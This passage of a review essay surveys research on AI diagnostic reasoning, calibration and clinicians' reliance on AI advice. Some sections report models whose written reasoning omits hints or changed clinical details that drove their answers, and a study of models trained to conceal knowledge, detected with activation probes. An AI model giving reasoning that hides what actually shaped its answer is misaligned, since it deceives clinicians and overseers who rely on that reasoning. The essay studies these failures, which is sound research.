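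Planted text can influence a trace that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from R1-14B, all ending in the planted answer, and cut each one at several points. They placed the first part under the original question, without the planted text, and had the model finish it 30 times. When the planted text was a false claim, the model typically began giving the planted answer at least half the time from about a third of the way through the trace. When it was a bare assertion, this happened about 72% of the way through. The later rise might reflect when models normally settle on an answer, since the team did not run the same procedure on ordinary traces.

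### Changing one clinical word

The third kind of test alters a clinical detail and checks whether the written reasoning reflects the change. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model gave the same answer and still discussed acute mountain sickness in its reasoning.

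The team tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, which they edited by reversing severity, negating findings, and changing patients' age or sex. In 72.9% of cases with the open models, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. The closed models were left out of this figure because their reasoning was unavailable.

Most of the unchanged answers are not errors, since two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The reasoning's omission of the changed detail is more worrying but also ambiguous, because a patient's new age has little bearing on which nerve supplies a muscle. The mountain sickness case is more serious because the model reasoned about a condition that was no longer in the question.

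Corrupting the written steps had almost no effect on accuracy, and the models did as well without being told to reason step by step. Both results also support the team's view that much of the reasoning is decorative. Such reasoning would be a poor guide to the diagnoses a model had considered. But today's leading models may do better, because most of the open models tested had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the least decoupled of the competent ones, at 51%, had been trained to reason at length.

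### What these tests can say about omitted diagnoses

The removal tests concern only the reasons for the chosen answer. They show whether "silver hair" mattered to the choice of Chediak-Higashi syndrome, but not whether the model also represented another immune disorder. Changing a clinical word could reveal more about the other diagnoses if researchers asked for a ranked list. Changing "acute" to "chronic" should often reorder a differential even when the first diagnosis stays the same, but Xu and colleagues scored only the chosen option.

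Hint tests come closest to testing whether written reasoning reveals the diagnoses considered, because they show that a model can omit something that influenced its answer. Researchers could also use them to test for an omitted diagnosis directly, by checking whether the model's explanation for its hinted answer still mentions the diagnosis it gave without the hint. Afolabi and colleagues counted mentions of the hint instead. If the original diagnosis were missing from the explanation, researchers would still have to read the model's activations to learn whether it had represented that diagnosis after seeing the hint. Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that when coherent reasoning leaves out a shortcut the model used, only internal access can reveal it.

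Sometimes a reviewer can find the missed diagnosis in the model's written reasoning. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a patient for whom a model listed lymphoma of the skin as a possibility but settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a different cancer. In another case, the model diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting a blood count or naming any alternative, and missed an acute leukaemia. Here a reviewer cannot tell from the text whether the model represented leukaemia but left it out, or never represented it.

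A single reasoning trace is also limited evidence of which diagnoses a model considers. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models' written reasoning was inconsistent across clinically similar cases, so a diagnosis missing from one trace might appear in the trace for a similar case.

### Asking for the differential

The best-known study of what models say when asked for a differential is *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), from the US hospital group Mass General Brigham. It tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages, beginning with the history, examination and first results, and answered questions about the differential, tests, final diagnosis and treatment.

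Failure rates were highest for the differential, "often exceeding 0.80", and lowest for the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, makes the stronger claim that all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, and that all of them failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

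The second figure depends heavily on the scoring rule. The questions asked models to select every option that applied, and medical students matched the models' free-text answers to the options. A response counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all eight right with probability

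$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

so it fails 83% of such questions, even though most of its individual judgements are right. A final diagnosis usually requires only one correct choice.

The paper also reports accuracy, which apparently gives partial credit. The models averaged 81 to 90% on that measure across all question types. In the paper's regression, they scored about 21 percentage points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses. That is a real weakness, but much smaller than the press release suggests.

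The failure rate also combines two errors that matter very differently to a patient. For the young man with chest pain, a model would fail if it left out a collapsed lung. It would also fail if it listed every correct condition, including the collapsed lung, plus one that the answer key excludes. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers, but the failure rate alone cannot show this because it also counts answers that list too many diagnoses.

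The 21 models ranged from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the preeclampsia case, was among the weakest. The researchers turned off web search and any optional reasoning setting. Models designed for reasoning still did better than the rest. All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do with reasoning turned on.

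There is better evidence that models commit to an answer too readily. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 exam questions. Five leading models still chose one of the remaining options 55 to 81% of the time. Instructions that emphasised safety reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### Whether asking is enough

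One objection is that a hospital should ask better questions instead of reading activations. It could ask for the dangerous diagnoses separately from the likely ones, or have several copies of a model challenge one another. Models have compared well with physicians without anyone reading their activations. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes a system that simulates a panel of experts and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) summarises a study by Brodeur and colleagues in which a model matched or outperformed physicians on text-based triage and reasoning under uncertainty.

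This reply is persuasive for the treating doctor, who needs "collapsed lung" on the list and has no particular reason to care whether the model represented it during its first answer. How much she can trust the percentages on such a list is a separate question.

Evidence from outside medicine also favours asking the model over probing it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a test in which a very small model answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic problems, though only half had valid conclusions. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but comparing the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887. In a larger model of the same family, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.008. Showing the small model four worked examples raised its accuracy from 50% to 82%. So most of what seemed hidden was available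 from the output or from a better prompt. The probe's advantage was larger on short spatial puzzles, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.59.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested models that researchers had trained to conceal information. Internal readings consistently helped an auditor who otherwise had only the models' ordinary answers. Writing the first words of a model's reply and letting it continue worked better, succeeding over 90% of the time in two of the settings. A clinical model presumably hasn't been trained to conceal diagnoses, so asking it should be at least as effective.

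To show that internal readings add something in medicine, researchers would have to compare them with these alternatives on the same patients. The early notes suggested above for a study of rival diagnoses would suit this too. For each patient, the researchers would collect:

- the model's ordinary answer and any written reasoning
- its differential when asked directly, including dangerous conditions
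- every diagnosis it names when it answers the ordinary question twenty times
- a differential from a second model that has only the patient's note
- the internal reading from the run that produced the ordinary answer

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) used a similar design for a word-guessing game, with direct questions and a second model's guesses as baselines. No published study appears to have applied this design to diagnoses.

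Repeated answers are a demanding baseline. If a model mentions a collapsed lung in only 5% of its answers, the chance that it comes up at least once in twenty is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

An internal reading would be most useful for a diagnosis that the model represents but almost never writes down.

Researchers should count the missed diagnoses that only the internal reading finds. Suppose the ordinary answers leave out a dangerous disease in 100 patients. Asking directly recovers 80 of these diagnoses, and repeated answers and the second model recover another 12. An internal reading adds nothing if it finds 70 diagnoses that are all among these 92, but it may be worth having if it finds 4 of the remaining 8. Researchers should allow every method the same number of suggestions per patient, since a list of thirty diagnoses will include almost any disease. As a further control, they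 could substitute a reading from another patient's run, which should not help.

If the young man's lung had collapsed and the model had told him to rest, an expert auditing the harm afterward could ask the model for a differential diagnosis and might well see "collapsed lung" on the list. This would show that the model can name the disease when asked, but not that it represented the disease when it produced the advice. To check that, the expert would have to rerun the original text and read the activations.

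## How well models' diagnostic confidence matches outcomes

A doctor who asks a model for its full differential can also ask for a percentage beside each diagnosis. "Collapsed lung, 3%" is far more useful than "collapsed lung, possible", provided that about 3 in 100 patients who get that figure really have a collapsed lung. A model whose percentages pass this test at every level $p$ is perfectly calibrated:

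$$P(\text{diagnosis is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Researchers never have enough patients to check every value of $p$, so they sort $N$ diagnoses into $M$ groups of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group $B_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

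The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both.

### A worked example with ten diagnoses

In this made-up table, a model diagnoses ten patients. The last two columns show what happens when someone changes its 90% confidence to 80% and its 70% confidence to 20%.

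| Model's diagnosis | Confidence | Right? | Squared error | Corrected confidence | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Pneumonia | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Kidney stone | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Collapsed lung | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Muscle strain | 90% | no | 0.81 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Migraine | 70% | yes | 0.09 | 20% | 0.64 |
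| Gallstones | 70% | no | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Heart failure | 70% | no | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Viral infection | 70% | no | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Acid reflux | 70% | no | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 |

At 90% confidence, the model was right in four of five cases, a gap of 0.10. At 70%, it was right in one of five, a gap of 0.50. The ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30. The squared errors across the ten cases add up to 2.90, so the Brier score is 0.29.

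Yet the model ranks its diagnoses well. A random right diagnosis has higher confidence than a random wrong one 80% of the time, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.80. The correction leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged but lowers the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.16. (It would do less well on new patients, because it was fitted to these ten.)

A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that gave 50% to all ten diagnoses would have an ECE of 0, but its confidence would not distinguish correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. Its Brier score would be 0.25, which is still better than the original model's 0.29.

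*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a multicentre study of four blistering diseases of the mouth, included 200 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3. Their Brier scores for the top diagnosis were nearly equal, at 0.104 and 0.109, but Claude's ECE was 0.251 and Gemini's was 0.083. Underconfidence would explain Claude's figures, since a model that gives 70% to answers that are always right has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of only 0.09. ECE penalizes underconfidence and overconfidence equally, although a doctor would much prefer an underconfident model.

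### Calibrating the whole list

All of this concerns one diagnosis per patient, but a differential lists several, and more than one can be correct. If a man has both pneumonia and a clot in the lung, a model whose percentages must add up to 100 can give each only 50%, however strong the evidence for both. Giving each disease its own yes-or-no probability avoids this, but then each disease must be calibrated separately, and there are few cases of the rare, dangerous ones to calibrate with.

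The list of diagnoses a model chooses from may also omit the true disease. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) uses real hospital records and asks a model to choose between appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis. Those options are enough for the study because its patients all have one of the four diseases, but in an emergency department the pain might come from a kidney stone, which is not on the list.

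A model can be well calibrated on its top diagnosis and still assign poor probabilities to those lower on its list. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, models give four diagnoses whose probabilities add up to 1. Several models gave substantial probability to clinically unacceptable diagnoses, even when their list also contained a plausible one.

Hospitals also differ in how common each disease is. If a disease has prevalence $\pi$ where researchers calibrated the model and $\pi'$ where doctors use it, the odds need the same correction as the chest-pain probe scores did:

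$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the model gives a man a 30% chance of a collapsed lung, and this figure is right for a hospital where 3% of such men have one. At a specialist chest hospital where 12% do, the same symptoms would mean a 65% chance. This calculation assumes that the disease looks the same in both places, which is doubtful if the specialist hospital sees mostly severe or unusual cases.

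### Stated percentages

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 exam questions from each of 20 medical specialties and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100 after each answer.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
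| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. The average expected calibration error (ECE) across models ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a single overall figure can hide poor calibration in a particular specialty.

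Some of this error is noise. On 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would show an ECE of about 0.024, and more if its answers fell into several confidence groups. An underconfident model can have an ECE of 0.10 with hardly any wrong answers, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to suggest that this score means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten.

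*Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested a model on multiple-choice questions about medical images, where each question had one right answer. The model's confidence averaged 97.9% when it was right and 95.4% when it was wrong, so a hospital could hardly choose a confidence threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Token probabilities

Averaging the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its answer can overstate its confidence in a long medical name, although these probabilities look more objective. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity", which the model wrote in five tokens. The model gave the first token, "Ant", a low probability, but the other four were almost inevitable after it, so the average came to 0.754.

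Suppose "Ant" had a probability of 0.10 and each later token 0.92. The average would be 0.76, but the chance of writing the whole name, which is the product, would be only 0.07. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each diagnosis by its perplexity given the case description, as computed by an independent model. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, and in this example it would be 1.7, close to the minimum of 1 for a completely predictable name.

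Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, avoid the averaging. They take the log-probability $\ell(y)$ of each complete name on a list of ten candidates and rescale:

$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(\ell(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\ell(y'))}$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) of seven open-weight models ranged from 0.31 to 0.78. These models often answered before they had enough evidence, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for complete exam questions.

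### Agreement across repeated answers

Agreement among repeated answers was the best error signal in Liu's steering study, and it works with any model, but it misses errors that the model repeats. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient whose only symptom is fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model that has seen flu far more often may answer "flu" nearly every time.

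A comparison of 27 confidence methods found that none was consistently best. Stated confidence separated right diagnoses from wrong ones better than token probabilities or agreement did on two sets of doctor–patient dialogues, but agreement did best on exam cases. The comparison tested two models that are now old, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1.

The study also gave the models between 1% and 100% of each case and tested whether average confidence rose with accuracy. GPT-4.1's stated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.98 to 0.99 on all three datasets. This is encouraging, but each correlation is based on six points and does not measure calibration. Confidence that rose from 90% to 95% while accuracy rose from 10% to 60% could produce an equally high correlation.

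Ren and colleagues argue that confidence should depend on whether the doctor has collected enough information. Their method looks up the findings expected for a diagnosis and sorts them into supported, missing and contradicted. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gave appendicitis a confidence of only 30 because several decisive findings were missing. On one of the dialogue sets, the method raised Llama-3.1's AUROC by 0.129 over the average of the existing methods.

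### Probes on activations

The best evidence that a probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated probabilities comes from outside medicine. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model's forecasts of future events on 3,020 runs. The probe and the stated probabilities ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe had a lower expected calibration error (0.044 against 0.093). When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. On forecasts from an unfamiliar source, the probe's error was 0.064 and the stated probabilities' error was 0.178, a wider gap.

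But researchers had trained the probe on outcomes, which gave it an advantage. Since the probe and the model's stated confidence ranked cases equally well, a simple correction that turned "93%" into 70% and "75%" into 44% might roughly match the probe without access to activations. The probe's better performance on the unfamiliar source is harder to explain this way.

Medical probes have been less well calibrated. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tested probes that detect wrong medical answers. Even after Platt scaling, their expected calibration error was above 0.05 in 15 of 16 combinations of model and writing style. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, did worse, probably because it overfitted the small sample.

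Most comparisons of models with physicians have measured accuracy. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, DeepSeek-V3 correctly diagnosed 90.0% of 154 real emergency patients, compared with 77.5% for 15 junior emergency physicians. The study also measured the breadth of the differentials and the response time, but not calibration. No study yet seems to have compared models' and physicians' calibration on the same real patients.

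### Probabilities over a fixed list

In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, a study from October 2026, researchers drew up 8 to 12 candidate diagnoses plus "other" for each case and had DeepSeek V3.2 divide 100% probability among them. They kept the list the same as evidence arrived so they could track the probability the model gave each diagnosis.

On 120 case states, the ECE was 0.135, which sounds tolerable. The other scores are much worse. For a full list, the Brier score adds up the squared errors of all the candidates:

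$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{list}} = \sum_j (p_j - y_j)^2$$

The model scored 0.872, only slightly better than the 0.89 to 0.92 it would have scored by splitting the probability evenly over 9 to 13 options. Its log loss, which heavily penalises giving almost no probability to the true diagnosis, was 3.63, worse than the 2.2 to 2.6 for an even split. A third of the states contained only the patient's first presentation, but limited evidence doesn't justify these scores, because the model could always have spread its probability more evenly. A real differential would also be harder, because the list here always included the true diagnosis, so "other" was never correct.

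The distributions were also unstable. When the researchers repeated an identical request, the top diagnosis stayed the same 75% of the time, and reordering the list reduced this to 65%. They describe the reading as "a separate elicitation call, not the model's internal belief". That warning is sound, because a model could give a collapsed lung a 2% probability when asked even if its activations contained a strong trace of that diagnosis.

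### Answering before the evidence is in

A model's confidence should be low when it has little evidence. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 1,035 cases piece by piece and told them to wait to answer until they had enough information. More than 55% of answers came within the first two turns. One medical model, Med42-70B, answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options.

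The models could revise their answers later, and this usually helped. On one set of exam cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.5% of the time and its final answers 94.8%. When the researchers withheld the question until the model had seen all the evidence, it scored 95.0%. Among the commercial models, changes from wrong to right were up to 10.6 times as common as changes from right to wrong.

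Laboratory results triggered early answers. GPT-5-mini answered immediately in 75% of cases when the results came in the second of ten turns, compared with 14% when they came in the fifth.

Feng and colleagues split 1,050 published case reports into single observations and marked the point at which the evidence ruled out nine rival diagnoses. Three AI models had to agree on that point, and people checked only some of the cases. A model's first answer ended the case. The table shows the results when the researchers turned on "thinking", in which the model reasons at length before acting.

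| Model | Answered too early, thinking off → on | Accuracy of answers, off → on | ECE, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% → 99.7% | 10.9% → 11.3% | 0.65 → 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% → 99.7% | 30.5% → 12.0% | 0.78 → 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% → 99.6% | 59.2% → 13.9% | 0.55 → 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% → 99.6% | 55.4% → 17.3% | 0.67 → 0.87 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% → 94.9% | 70.2% → 37.8% | 0.36 → 0.76 |
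| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% → 94.1% | 72.9% → 36.8% | 0.31 → 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% → 97.3% | 70.5% → 28.5% | 0.37 → 0.40 |

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.90 at 12% accuracy means the model was almost certain of its answers, though 88% of them were wrong. This may be partly because the model had already named a diagnosis in its reasoning and then repeated it with near certainty. The token probability would then reflect the text the model had just written more than the patient's evidence.

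The models often recognised the right disease later. Where a model had not yet answered when the evidence became sufficient, it gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. Blocking early answers raised accuracy in the affected cases by 30 to 48 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, gave no answer in 60% of cases, though about 85% of the answers it did give were right. A system that retrieved distinguishing findings and checked the evidence before each answer raised the model's overall accuracy from 34% to 85%, without reading any activations.

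*From Hindsight to Foresight* shows how much a single finding can change a model's diagnosis. A 50-year-old man with a two-month cough had Valley fever, a fungal infection, but the model diagnosed a common airway condition. When the researchers added that he had been hiking near Phoenix, where the fungus lives, the model got the diagnosis right in all five trials. When they instead added a positive fungal stain, it diagnosed a fungal infection other than Valley fever every time.

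In 33 cases the model had misdiagnosed, adding the most useful missing fact corrected the diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than adding a control fact. In a separate test on 114 cases, the difference was only 11 points, so the model commonly recognizes the right diagnosis when given the key fact, but far from always. The model could solve every case in both tests when it saw all the information at once.

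*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) reports similar errors when models investigated real emergency chest-pain cases. Some models took a negative troponin, a blood test for heart damage, as ruling out a heart problem, and then never ordered the scan that would have revealed a clot in the lung or a torn aorta. Four emergency physicians missed dangerous diagnoses in 33.6% of cases, less often than four of the models did. However, the physicians' individual rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%, and they were using an unfamiliar system.

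### What an unstated hypothesis could add

If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident that a young man with chest pain has a strained muscle, the doctor still doesn't know which other diagnoses make up the remaining 20%. A harmless infection and a collapsed lung call for very different next steps. Reading the model's unstated hypotheses could help the doctor identify some of these possibilities and choose a test before settling on a diagnosis.

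Whether it adds anything to the percentages the model already gives is a question about frequencies. Let $D$ be the disease, $S$ the probability the model states for it, and $R$ the internal reading. The reading is informative only if

$$P(D \mid S, R) \neq P(D \mid S)$$

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 men a 3% chance of a collapsed lung, and 30 of them have one. If the model has a strong internal trace of that diagnosis for 150 of the men, and 15 of those 150 have a collapsed lung, the chance is 10% for men with a strong trace and 1.8% for the rest. A doctor could use that difference to decide who gets an X-ray first. If only 4 or 5 of the 150 have a collapsed lung, their rate is still about 3%, so the trace adds nothing to the stated estimate.

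Feng and colleagues have indirect evidence that the competing diagnoses carry such information. When they predicted which answers would be wrong from the model's confidence and the amount of evidence, the pooled AUROC was 0.845. It rose to 0.879 when they added how much that confidence had shifted between turns and how inclined the model was to answer. These predictions required output probabilities but no activations.

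An uncalibrated reading could easily do harm. A doctor who orders a scan when the probability of disease reaches 10% would order one if researchers converted the young man's probe score to 20% or 55%, but not if they converted it to 4%. A figure that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because a doctor who reads "collapsed lung, 0.4%" might send the man home. Like a probe score, an activation oracle's confidence is not a probability of disease, even if the oracle is good at identifying hidden words.

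Calibrating the reading would require data from patients with confirmed outcomes, ideally at the hospital that will use it. If 400 patients get a reading of 5% and 20 of them have the disease, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%.

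## Experiments on clinicians who receive AI advice

A well-calibrated reading helps the young man with chest pain only if his doctor responds to it sensibly. No one seems to have published an experiment in which clinicians saw a model's unstated hypotheses. But researchers have given clinicians many other kinds of AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and the results suggest how doctors might react to these hypotheses.

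### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias has an opposite, underreliance, which means rejecting advice that is right. To measure both, researchers can ask a clinician for a diagnosis, show her the advice, and let her change her mind:

$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{\text{right first answers dropped for wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

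$$\text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers kept despite right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients and then sees advice that is right for 80 of them. Her first answers are right for 60 of those 80 and for 15 of the other 20. After seeing the advice, she corrects 12 of the 20 errors it could have fixed and drops 6 of the 15 right answers it contradicted, so her score rises from 75 to 81. Underreliance left 8 of the 20 errors uncorrected, and automation bias made her drop 6 of the 15 right answers. Both rates are 40%, but underreliance accounts for more wrong diagnoses. Which fault leads to more errors therefore depends partly on how often the advice is right.

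When clinicians see the AI's advice before they answer, they give no unaided answer for comparison, so researchers need a group or a session without AI, which many studies lack. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as giving the clearest estimate of automation bias. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops are alarming, but they combine the harm of wrong suggestions with the loss of help from right ones.

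### Explanations on images

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured accuracy against a baseline. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

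Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline with a standard model and image explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not mitigate the harm. The explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports. To benefit, clinicians had to notice that the highlighted area had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

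Annotations on brain scans worked better. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 participants looked for bleeding in the same 50 head scans three times: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and that the advice was right in 80% of cases.

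When annotated advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI. A reader who is right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 88% of the time with this advice. Rejecting correct advice did more damage overall than following wrong advice, partly because the design gave participants four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to follow wrong advice.

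AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues in which heatmaps also seemed to protect radiologists from wrong AI ratings. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Six radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own decision, and changed a correct first reading to match it in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. With heatmaps, both figures fell to about 17%. But the heatmap session came last, after the radiologists had already seen every scan twice. If the unaltered model produced the heatmaps, they may also have contradicted the false ratings, which a heatmap for a genuine AI error would not do.

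In the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, only eight studies had a low risk of bias. In one of these, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

An annotation helps most when the doctor can check it. A radiologist can look at an outlined spot and decide whether it is blood, but the annotation "collapsed lung, represented but not mentioned" gives her nothing to look at. People defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

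### Wrong answers from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians.

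Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If all the harm came from the three altered cases, reasoning scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

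Like the mammogram experiment, the trial was weakened by the lack of a group without AI. Some of the physicians given flawed advice may have done as well as they would have alone. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from a model's errors.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed a case, then diagnosed it again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. Misleading answers left their diagnoses unchanged or made them worse, and seeing the reasoning did not help. The odds ratio was 54, but its confidence interval, from 7 to 6,921, is so wide that the study can indicate only the direction of the effect, not its size.

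Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested whether doctors learn from experience which AI advice to ignore, in a study of 223 doctors that Khusainov (2026) reports in the Russian outlet Medical Insider. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI system classified the patients by how well they would supposedly respond, and the doctors learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following wrong classifications despite these outcomes, and in one experiment they failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

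Persuasive explanations can help on average and still make errors worse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. A written explanation from a language model raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a fraction $a$ of cases, the average effect is

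$$13.4\,a - 21.1\,(1-a)$$

In the study, the AI was right 10 times out of 12 ($a$ = 10/12), so the written explanation gave a net gain of 7.7 points. The prediction alone gave a net gain of 4.8 points, combining a gain of 8.6 when the AI was right with a loss of 14.6 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other accuracies, the written explanation would be worse than the prediction alone when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. In the chest-pain example, only 22% of the monitor's flags were correct, which is below that threshold.

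### One diagnosis or a list

*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), from Google, is the best-known early study of AI-generated lists of diagnoses. Twenty internal medicine physicians worked through 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, listing up to ten diagnoses for each case. They did this first unaided, then with either search engines and reference works or those plus a version of the language model PaLM 2 that Google had trained further on medical data.

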